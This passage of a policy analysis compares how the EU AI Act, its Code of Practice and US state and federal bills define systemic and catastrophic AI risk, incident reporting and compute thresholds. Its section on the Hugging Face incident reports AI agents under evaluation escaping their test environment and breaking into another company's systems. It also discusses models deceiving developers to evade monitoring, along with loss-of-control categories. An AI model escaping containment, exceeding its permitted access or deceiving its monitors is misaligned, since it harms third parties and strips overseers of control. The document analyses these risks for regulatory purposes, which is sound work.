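Read literally, the definition makes the listed harms matter only because they affect the market. Hacker and colleagues object that discrimination can violate human dignity on a large scale while its effect on the market stays indirect or diffuse. They suggest that the restriction stems from the Act's legal basis, an EU treaty article on harmonising the internal market. However, they point out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rests on the same article and has no such restriction. The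 restriction probably makes little difference for the worst disasters, since a pandemic or a long power cut would certainly disrupt the market. It could matter more for harms to rights and democratic institutions, where a provider might argue that there was no measurable effect on trade.

The value chain runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use those products. Evidence of propagation could be a count of the products that depend on a model, along with tests showing the same flaw in several of them. This evidence suits a defect, such as a security hole that hundreds of companies inherit, much better than a biological attack, where one person might get all the necessary help in a single conversation and the pathogen then spreads outside the value chain.

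A model that escapes its developer's control during testing fits the definition even less well, because it may not yet have any customers. Yet Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development, and loss of control is one of the Code's four specified risks. The Act makes more sense on a broad reading, under which it is enough that the impact *could* spread widely once the model is in use, or that the model itself could spread, but the wording would still support a provider that preferred a narrow reading.

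*Recital 110* gives an open-ended list of examples, from major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors to effects on democratic processes and the dissemination of discriminatory content. For some risks, it gives the start of a pathway that an evaluator could design a test around, such as lower barriers to entry for weapons development or help with finding software vulnerabilities. For harm to privacy, it gives little more than the topic. The list is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(65), which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Older models produce discriminatory content too, so a provider could accept that the recital mentions this risk and still deny that it is specific to those capabilities.

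### What the Code adds

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 1,400 participants. The European Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations", whereas Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. The article requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard (an official technical standard) to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

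Signing the Code is meant to simplify compliance, because signatories can demonstrate it by following the Code. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 uses that phrase for harmonised standards. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not listed.

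A signatory starts by identifying risks, and it must always include four.

| Specified risk | Route described in the Code | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or significantly increases the damage they could do | Easier than with what, and by how much |
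| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself | What harm follows, and how long the loss must last |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities or automating operations | Which attackers, and what counts as large-scale |
| Harmful manipulation | The model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | How to distinguish this from ordinary persuasion, and how much change counts |

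These entries are more useful than Article 3(65) because they give a provider a starting point, but none is a complete pathway. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks both depend on the word "significantly", and neither has a baseline. The Code is more exact about protecting models against theft. It defines an outside attacker as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company, which is specific enough for a security tester to use. It has no equivalent description of the people who might misuse a model to make a weapon.

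The signatory must also search for further risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and must consider incidents, near misses and information about similar models. It then examines where each risk might come from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 "propensities" (tendencies, such as acting without regard for the law) and 13 other factors, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. This comes close to the duty to search for unlisted pathways favoured in the previous section, and an inspector could ask to see the list and the reasons for dropping items from it. However, one acceptable reason is that a risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so a signatory could use the Act's vagueness to shorten the list.

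For each remaining risk, the signatory writes "appropriate" scenarios and largely chooses their number and level of detail. The Code does not expressly require a scenario to specify an actor at this stage, but its rules on testing create indirect pressure to do so. When evaluators try to bring out a model's full abilities, they must at least match the skill of the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. A scenario that refers only to "malicious actors" doesn't tell them what level of skill to match.

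The next step is risk modelling, which the Code's glossary describes as a structured process for specifying "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". This is the closest that EU law on frontier models comes to explicitly requiring a written risk pathway, and it appears in the glossary of a voluntary document. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary places beyond best practice. However, methods for modelling these risks are immature, so a provider could meet the standard with a fairly weak risk model.

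The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but the Code also accepts a single word such as "moderate", which is as hard to prove wrong as "significantly".

### Tiers that providers set for themselves

To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory divides it into tiers. It must use tiers for the four specified risks and define them by what the model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. For other risks, it may use another kind of acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

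The hospital example from the previous section, again with invented figures, shows how this might work. A provider could define a lower tier as completing an intrusion into a realistic hospital test network in one in 20 attempts, and a higher tier as one in two. Its new model succeeds in one in 30, below both tiers. But the Code requires a safety margin for testing errors, later model improvements and possible safeguard failures. If the evaluators had only a week and used basic tools, the provider might treat the lower tier as reached and add the safeguards before release.

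A signatory to the Code may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. This commits the provider to stopping when the risks are unacceptable, but the provider decides what is acceptable. It must justify how its risk tiers keep the risk acceptable and give an unredacted copy of its framework to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code sets no maximum level of risk, numerical or otherwise, so two signatories could choose very different tiers for the same danger.

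CSET thinks it critical that providers set the tiers beforehand, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before deciding whether to release a model. Under the Code, however, a provider can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before placing the model on the market, when it may already know many of the test results. It can also update the framework later, with a changelog that explains what changed and why. The AI Office could ask about a tier raised shortly before a release, since the changelog would record it, but the Code doesn't set a waiting period before the new tier applies.

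The Code also has a lighter procedure for a "similarly safe or safer" model, one that scores no higher than an earlier reference model on relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different scenario. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model gives the comparison a definite baseline, but a model that passes can itself become a reference model if its provider has completed the full assessment process, so small increases could accumulate from one model to the next.

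### Is the link from capability to risk only assumed?

Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act's causal link between capabilities and systemic risk is "assumed rather than demonstrated". She writes that treating the risk as a technical property of models leaves out where people deploy them and which institutions oversee their use, both of which help determine whether harm occurs. This is a fair criticism of recital 111, which states that systemic risks result from high capabilities but gives no argument for it.

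It applies less well to the regime as a whole. Recital 110 lists access to tools and release strategies among the influences on systemic risk, and the European Commission states that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. Signatories also have to consider the vulnerability of the environment a model might affect, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

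Providers must define the compulsory tiers by model capabilities, and any other criteria are optional. A tier for cyberattacks could therefore stay the same even if hospitals greatly improved their defences. The provider has to demonstrate the link from capability to harm when it justifies its tiers. Outsiders may never see that justification, because signatories publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

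### Too narrow for some harms, too broad for some models

Critics have called the EU definition too narrow in the harms it covers and too broad in the models it covers, and both criticisms can be right.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU's definition is too narrow because it starts from the capabilities of the most advanced models and gives too little weight to other sources of harm. Older language models have helped spread disinformation, and conventional image-recognition models have produced discrimination on a large scale. An older model inside thousands of applications may matter more to society than a newer one with few users. Financial regulators have long studied how institutions bring each other down, and AI failures could spread in a similar way when several models fail together or when a platform amplifies a model's errors. The Code only partly corrects this narrowness, because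 it includes fundamental rights among its five broad types of risk but not among its four specified risks.

Carey finds a related gap between models and systems. A model is a mathematical object that can do nothing until someone builds it into a system, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications. The model's provider bears the duties on systemic risk. A company that builds a system on the model may have only transparency duties, unless the system belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories. The harm may therefore occur in a product whose maker has no duty to assess systemic risk. The Code is meant to narrow the gap by having model providers consider the software around a model where this is reasonably foreseeable, but they can't foresee every product their customers will build.

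Carey also argues that the compute presumption can bring in models that pose no systemic risk. The classification is binary, so a model that barely qualifies faces the same statutory duties as the most dangerous one, although the Code allows less scrutiny where the risk is lower. The search for further risks is also broad. The Code's examples include privacy, economic security, the environment and "non-human welfare". A provider could spend much of its effort explaining why its model poses no systemic risk in most of these areas.

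The chairs shared the concern about breadth. They wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, because they consider specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and state that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues would find the last proposal hard to accept, since it would confirm the restriction they most want to remove.

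Their own solution is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate, which the Act combines. Systemic risk would mean a serious harm that can spread widely, whatever model causes it. Legislators could then limit the duties to certain models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or concentrating the regulator's staff on the most likely sources of harm. This would be a clear improvement, because the law could still cover only a dozen providers without implying that other models cannot cause a systemic risk. It would not supply the missing pathways, so something like the Code's procedure would still be necessary.

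### The case for open wording

The chairs describe the safety chapter as the product of difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The best argument for leaving much of it open is that exact rules can lock in a mistake. Carey gives the example of EU fisheries law, which regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape and stocks would survive. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish, because removing them left a poorer genetic stock for breeding. The rule was precise and easy to check, but the theory behind it was doubtful. A 2024 law that set out detailed risk pathways for AI models could easily have had the same problem.

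The Code's recitals rely on similar reasoning. Because AI is developing quickly, signatories accept that they should interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Under the precautionary principle, they should also consider where current trends lead when the data don't yet allow a complete assessment. If it is unclear which risks count, they agree to interpret the list in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. A provider would therefore struggle to justify ignoring a new route to mass casualties just because it wasn't listed. The chairs also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

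Carey replies that open wording defers the decision, because the Act leaves the companies that create the risk to define it. He wrote while the Code was still in draft, but the final version keeps that arrangement. Khutsishvili, by contrast, thinks the Act's categories are too fixed for a science that is still changing, and she would treat them as provisional. Simply tightening or loosening the definition would therefore satisfy only one of them.

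Open-ended wording seems easier to defend in rules for identifying risks than in rules for accepting them. A provider that investigates an irrelevant risk wastes some of its analysts' time, but if it accepts a risk too readily, other people may bear the harm while the provider earns the revenue from the release. The Code is more exact about acceptance, where it requires measurable tiers, but it lets the provider set their level. A provider outside the Code does not have to set tiers unless the Commission requires something equivalent as an adequate means of complying with Article 55.

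## How do American laws and bills list catastrophic risks?

American legislators have written into statute much of what the EU left to a voluntary code. California's SB 53 sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and lists three ways a frontier model might cause them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the federal FRONTIER bill adapts California's definitions. A developer can exclude some risks by reading SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is hardly possible with Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act. But SB 53's definition combines exact figures with words such as "material" and "meaningful", which lawyers could interpret differently.

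The definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must plan for. SB 53 defines a safety framework as a company's protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the company may lawfully leave out of its framework a danger that doesn't meet the definition.

### California's definition, phrase by phrase

The statute, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, starts with "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to severe harm. The words "storage" and "use" cover models the developer hasn't released, such as one that thieves could copy from its servers.

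SB 53 uses the words "foreseeable" and "material" instead of a probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help cause 1,000 deaths. The risk is clearly foreseeable, since the developer has estimated it, but SB 53 has no rule for deciding whether it is material. The developer could argue that it isn't, because the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, and a regulator could reply that any credible route to 1,000 deaths is material.

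"Materially contribute" describes the causal link between the model and the harm. In the earlier biological example, a model raised the success rate of attacks from 1% to 1.4%. If every attacker used the model, about 29% of the successful attacks (0.4 ÷ 1.4) would have failed without it. An ordinary negligence claim would usually fail at 29%, because the claimant has to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. "Materially contribute" looks like a looser test, but SB 53 doesn't specify how much looser.

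Under SB 53, the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The July 2025 version of the bill set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The lower figure makes little difference for a pandemic, but it could matter for a poison gas release or a hospital shutdown, where 60 or 80 victims are plausible. A serious injury counts the same as a death, and SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury".

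The property figure is inexact because it is not always clear which losses count. SB 53 counts "tangible or intangible property", and shares are intangible property. If an AI failure knocked 0.2% off the share price of a company worth $500 billion, someone could argue that the shareholders' $1 billion loss was a catastrophe. The federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), prevents that argument by excluding "the loss of value of equity". Neither text makes clear whether lost sales or the cost of treating patients elsewhere would count, although these could be the largest losses from an attack on hospitals.

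All of this harm must arise from a "single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of three things:

- **Weapons assistance:** it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Unsupervised crime:** without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
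- **Evasion:** it evades the control of its developer or user.

These entries describe only the beginnings of pathways. The weapons entry specifies a model property but no actor, so it does not distinguish a lone novice from a state laboratory. The evasion entry does not specify how a model that has evaded control would injure 51 people. It is also very broad. A chatbot that ignores a user's request to stop has arguably evaded that user's control, and only the severity figures exclude such trivial cases.

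SB 53 then excludes three sources of risk. The most important is information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This sets a fairly strict baseline, because it compares the model with a world that has libraries and websites but no foundation models. A developer can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This avoids the problem described earlier, where each new model adds a little risk to the last and the total keeps growing.

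Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use. The remaining exclusion covers harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion adds almost nothing, though it may reassure companies whose models are built into other people's products.

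### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act with its own definitions, but the final version replaced much of their text with wording close to that of California's SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 "closely related" statutes. The FRONTIER bill's wording differs from California's in several places.

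| Text | Status in December 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Incidents and related duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised crime or evasion | Report within 15 days; loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same figures and same "foreseeable and material" test as California | Report within 72 hours |
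| Illinois SB 315 | Applies from the start of 2027 | Same general approach as California | Much the same duties as the other states, plus independent audits |
| FRONTIER bill, as introduced | Pending in the House | Same figures; weapons assistance means help "not publicly available", and includes cyber weapons | Report within 72 hours; loss of control counts without any injury |

The FRONTIER bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released on 4 June 2026. Saxena reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up by subject. They spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions in response to comments, according to a press release that Capitol Releases reproduces. LegiScan's legislation-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists two more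 sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to its science committee and to Energy and Commerce.

Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version is therefore the only full text available. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, so a new version could look quite different then.

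Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws. Some are minor drafting errors. For example, the bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter, so its definition of a frontier developer depends on a "subsection (l)" that doesn't exist. Readers have to infer that this means definition 12, because l is the twelfth letter. The differences in the weapons clause matter more than these errors.

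### From "expert-level" to "not publicly available"

California's weapons clause concerns the quality of a model's help. Evaluators could test this by giving the same laboratory problems to the model and to specialists, then having other specialists grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The FRONTIER bill instead covers "assistance that is not publicly available", so evaluators have to compare the model's help with what anyone can already find. The laboratory trial described earlier, in which one group had AI models and the other only the internet, comes much closer to testing this.

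A novice whose cell cultures keep dying might show a model her notes and photographs, and the model might find a mistake that any competent technician would have found. This probably isn't expert-level help, so California's clause wouldn't cover it. The federal clause would, because no website could have examined her particular experiment. The federal wording seems better suited to lone attackers, who often lack practical skill more than information. However, it sets no minimum level of help. Much trivial advice is "not publicly available" simply because a model has tailored it to one person, and only the requirement of a material contribution to a large harm would exclude such advice.

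The phrase is also circular. Once a developer releases a model to everyone, the model's help is publicly available, so on a literal reading the clause could never apply to that model. The wording in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office is "not otherwise publicly available", and adding "otherwise" to the bill would solve this.

The FRONTIER bill would not settle whether help from rival models counts as publicly available. It keeps California's exclusion for information from sources "other than a foundation model", but its weapons clause doesn't include those words. A developer could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that help which any rival chatbot provides is therefore already publicly available. If a court agreed, the baseline in the weapons clause would move as rival models changed, while the one in the exclusion would stay fixed. Adding "from a source other than a foundation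 model" to the weapons clause would prevent this.

Adding cyber weapons to the list covers attacks that people direct themselves. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware that wiped computers around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. If hackers used a frontier model to write similar malware and launched it themselves, SB 53 would probably not treat this as a catastrophic risk. Its weapons clause omits cyber weapons, and its clause on unsupervised crime doesn't apply when people are in charge. The same gap affects the earlier example of a criminal group using a model to break into a hospital's network. The FRONTIER bill would cover both attacks if the harm were large enough.

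But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", and a cyber weapon is harder to recognise than a nerve agent because security staff test their own networks with many of the same tools that attackers use. Newly written code is also, almost by definition, not publicly available, so a model that writes any intrusion tool could meet this part of the clause. Whether the clause applies would then depend mainly on the severity figures, and a developer would need a risk model to estimate whether a particular tool could cause $1 billion of damage.

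### Testing the wording on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies share AI models. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, CFO Dive reports. The company said the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No deaths or injuries were reported, and property damage anywhere near $1 billion seems very unlikely.

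The wording that determines whether this incident was a catastrophic risk is nearly the same in SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill. The agents' conduct fits the clause on unsupervised crime fairly well, because breaking into another company's systems is a cyberattack. OpenAI could reply that its staff designed and started the test, which is a form of oversight. But it is hard to call that oversight meaningful unless someone chose Hugging Face as a target or approved the attack.

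The clause on evasion is less clear, because the texts don't specify whether a model must know that it is breaking a restriction. Anthropic found that its models had reached outside systems during tests, and suggested that Claude might have stayed offline if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A model that crosses a boundary nobody told it about has in one sense escaped its developer's control, but it may not have evaded that control.

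The definitions concern risk, so whether the agents' behaviour was a catastrophic risk then depends on the harm it could have caused, even though it had no victims. Agents with access to a platform that supplies models to many businesses might have tampered with those models and caused damage far beyond the platform. A regulator would have to show that this was foreseeable and material, and a developer could call it speculation. Both texts could support either position. The agents clearly completed some early steps in a pathway, but that is weaker evidence that the later ones were likely.

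Reporting duties depend on a separate term, "critical safety incident". SB 53 lists four kinds.

- **Access to model weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Materialised risk:** harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
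- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

The first and third entries don't apply because nobody was hurt. The entry on materialised risk presumably requires a harm of the size in the definition, so it doesn't apply either. The remaining entry covers deception. If an agent also hid its activity from OpenAI's monitors, the exception for evaluations might not protect the company, because the test was designed to elicit exploitation rather than deception. But someone would have to prove the deception and show that it indicated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Without that evidence, the Hugging Face breach was probably not a reportable incident under SB 53.

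California would still learn something, because SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a summary the company writes some weeks later is a poor substitute for a prompt incident report.

The laws in New York and Illinois did not yet apply in July 2026. A similar breach in 2027 would be treated the same way there as in California if their lists of incidents still require injury.

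Under the FRONTIER bill, the breach would probably have been reportable. The bill lists "Loss of control of such model" without requiring an injury or exempting evaluations. It would also require developers to state in their reports whether an incident involved internal use of a model. The sponsors seem to have had this kind of case in mind. The press release announcing the bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes a statement that describes an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

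The 72-hour deadline would start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is sensible because developers can't report incidents they don't know about, but it gives companies that monitor their agents poorly more time after an incident to report it. For incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the bill also requires a report to law enforcement within 24 hours.

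Removing the injury requirement creates a new problem, because neither text defines "loss of control". If the term covers anything a model does that its developer didn't want, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, large developers might have to file reports every day, and the serious ones would be hard to find. If it covers only a model that nobody can switch off, OpenAI could say that it regained control of its agents and had nothing to report. A definition based on observable events would help, such as a model entering a system without its operators' authorisation or continuing after an order to stop.

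The bill would also have done little to prevent the breach. It requires a company's safety framework to cover the protection of model weights against theft, among other subjects, but not the containment of a model during tests. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containment after the incident.

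Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its triggers include incidents with at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and attempts by a model to evade shutdown, according to an article on Lieu's office website that cites Politico. These figures are far lower than California's. But Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail), and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not cover the event that prompted it.

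The exception has a legitimate purpose. Evaluators have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and requiring a report every time they succeed would penalise thorough testing. The drafters could have kept that protection while limiting the exception to behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that it would not cover an agent that reaches a real company's computers.

### What the lists leave out

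SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill don't cover all large disasters. Suppose a frontier model controls the valves at a chlorine plant and misreads a sensor, and the escaping gas kills 60 residents. The model hasn't helped anyone build a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or evaded its operators. A human who made the same mistake might have been careless but would not have committed murder. On a natural reading, the accident falls outside all three pathways they list, even though it exceeds the casualty threshold. If the model had opened the valves on purpose, the disaster might be covered, but a court would have to decide what it means for a model to have the intent that murder normally requires.

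The lists also omit large-scale manipulation of public opinion, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess. If a model distorted an election, the harm would be hard to fit into any of the American pathways and could not be measured in injuries or damaged property.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is much broader. Its definition of an adverse AI incident includes loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives the people responsible for it. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify because, under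 the bill, loss of control includes a system operating beyond the scope its designers intended.

But the breadth makes part of the Senate bill hard to apply. If wages fall in a profession over five years, there is no single incident to investigate, and an economist would need to separate the effect of one model from the effects of other models, interest rates and trade. Two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about whether labour markets were still "healthy", and the bill includes no measure for deciding between them.

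The best reason for leaving slow harm out of the narrower laws is probably that their main duties, planning for a severe event and reporting incidents quickly, don't work well for a change that takes years and has many causes. Other laws can also deal with some of the omitted harms. The FRONTIER bill's sponsors say it would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, and state rules on how people deploy and use AI. A short list is also easier to pass, which mattered in California after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the more demanding SB 1047 in 2024.

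These reasons are weaker when harm comes from many small incidents. Suppose copies of one model, running without supervision, trick 200,000 people out of $10,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, and theft by false pretences is on the list. But if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes close to $1 billion. The victims could sue individually, yet no lawsuit over $10,000 would require the developer to plan for the flaw that made all the frauds possible. This kind of accumulation is an especially foreseeable way for AI to cause harm, because identical copies of a model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of conversations at once.

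A court might treat all the frauds as one incident because they have a common cause, but neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER bill defines "single incident". An insurance dispute after the attacks of September 2001 shows why the definition matters. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed over whether two aircraft striking two towers were one occurrence or two, with billions of dollars at stake. The courts found one occurrence under a policy form that defined the term to include a series of similar causes, but a jury found two for several insurers whose form left it undefined.

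Drafters could replace "a single incident" with "a single incident or a series of incidents with a common cause". They would have to limit what counts as a common cause, or every crime involving a popular model might be part of one incident. They could limit it to the same flaw in a model or the same run of a group of agents, either of which would be narrow enough for an investigator to trace.

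## Should coverage depend on compute, capability or the size of the developer?

Most enacted thresholds for coverage are based on training compute. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. California adds a revenue test for its strictest duties, and bills in Congress would use spending or capability.

### Counting the operations

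Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American one.

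The formula should count only the parameters used for each token, which in "sparse" models is a fraction of the total. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, training would take only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds. Two companies could therefore each advertise a 400-billion-parameter model when only one of the models had crossed the European threshold.

Developers can also estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the length of the training run. For example, 16,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 65 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can use this method to check a developer's figure against a data centre's records.

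The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to indicate whether a model is general-purpose at all, provided it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Other evidence can override this threshold. For example, the Commission would not treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech.

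### A presumption in Europe, a definition in America

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, links this early deadline to developers' practice of allocating compute before a training run.

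The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that it does so by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But under the wording of the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. Weak capabilities would help, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Even so, the Commission must reject arguments that aren't sufficiently substantiated.

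A model below the threshold can still qualify if it has high-impact capabilities, in which case its provider must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII. As Bommasani and colleagues summarise them, these include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the cost and energy use of training, benchmark results and the number of users. After a model is designated, its provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

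The American texts define a frontier model partly by the compute used to train it, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside the definition however dangerous it is.

| Text | What brings a model in | Role of the developer's size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), other evidence of high-impact capabilities, or designation | No separate size test |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Strictest duties apply from $500 million in revenue |
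| FRONTIER bill | More than 10^26 operations | Two tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test |
| AI Incident Reporting bill | "Capability or other thresholds" that the Commerce Department would set | The department would designate developers as well as models |

### Why compute is a poor guide to risk

Recital 111 of the AI Act says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Compute predicts generality and capability reasonably well among models built at about the same time with similar methods, but less reliably as methods change.

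If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. This is far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. A year later, it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both.

A threefold annual improvement is plausible, but the real rate is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. Their 95% interval ran from roughly 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an annual improvement of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. On that range, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. The estimate relied on models built up to 2023, so it may not describe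 newer methods well.

A developer can also use much less training compute through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Training a 20-billion-parameter model this way on 5 trillion tokens would take only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the larger model's training, yet the small model might gain much of the larger one's ability. Maldonado reports that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but that the March 2026 amendments removed this. Counting the larger model's compute as well would cover capable distilled models, but it would also cover every harmless small model distilled from a large one.

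Training compute also excludes the computing power used to run a model after training. In the earlier example, a model breaks into a hospital test network in one attempt out of 30. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who runs it 30 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 runs raise this to 97%. The gain would be smaller if the model kept failing for the same reason, but its training compute would be the same however many times it ran. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, find that computing power at the time of use and reinforcement learning have both become more important relative to pre-training. Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Reinforcement learning does count towards a total for all training,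 as in the EU Act and the FRONTIER bill.

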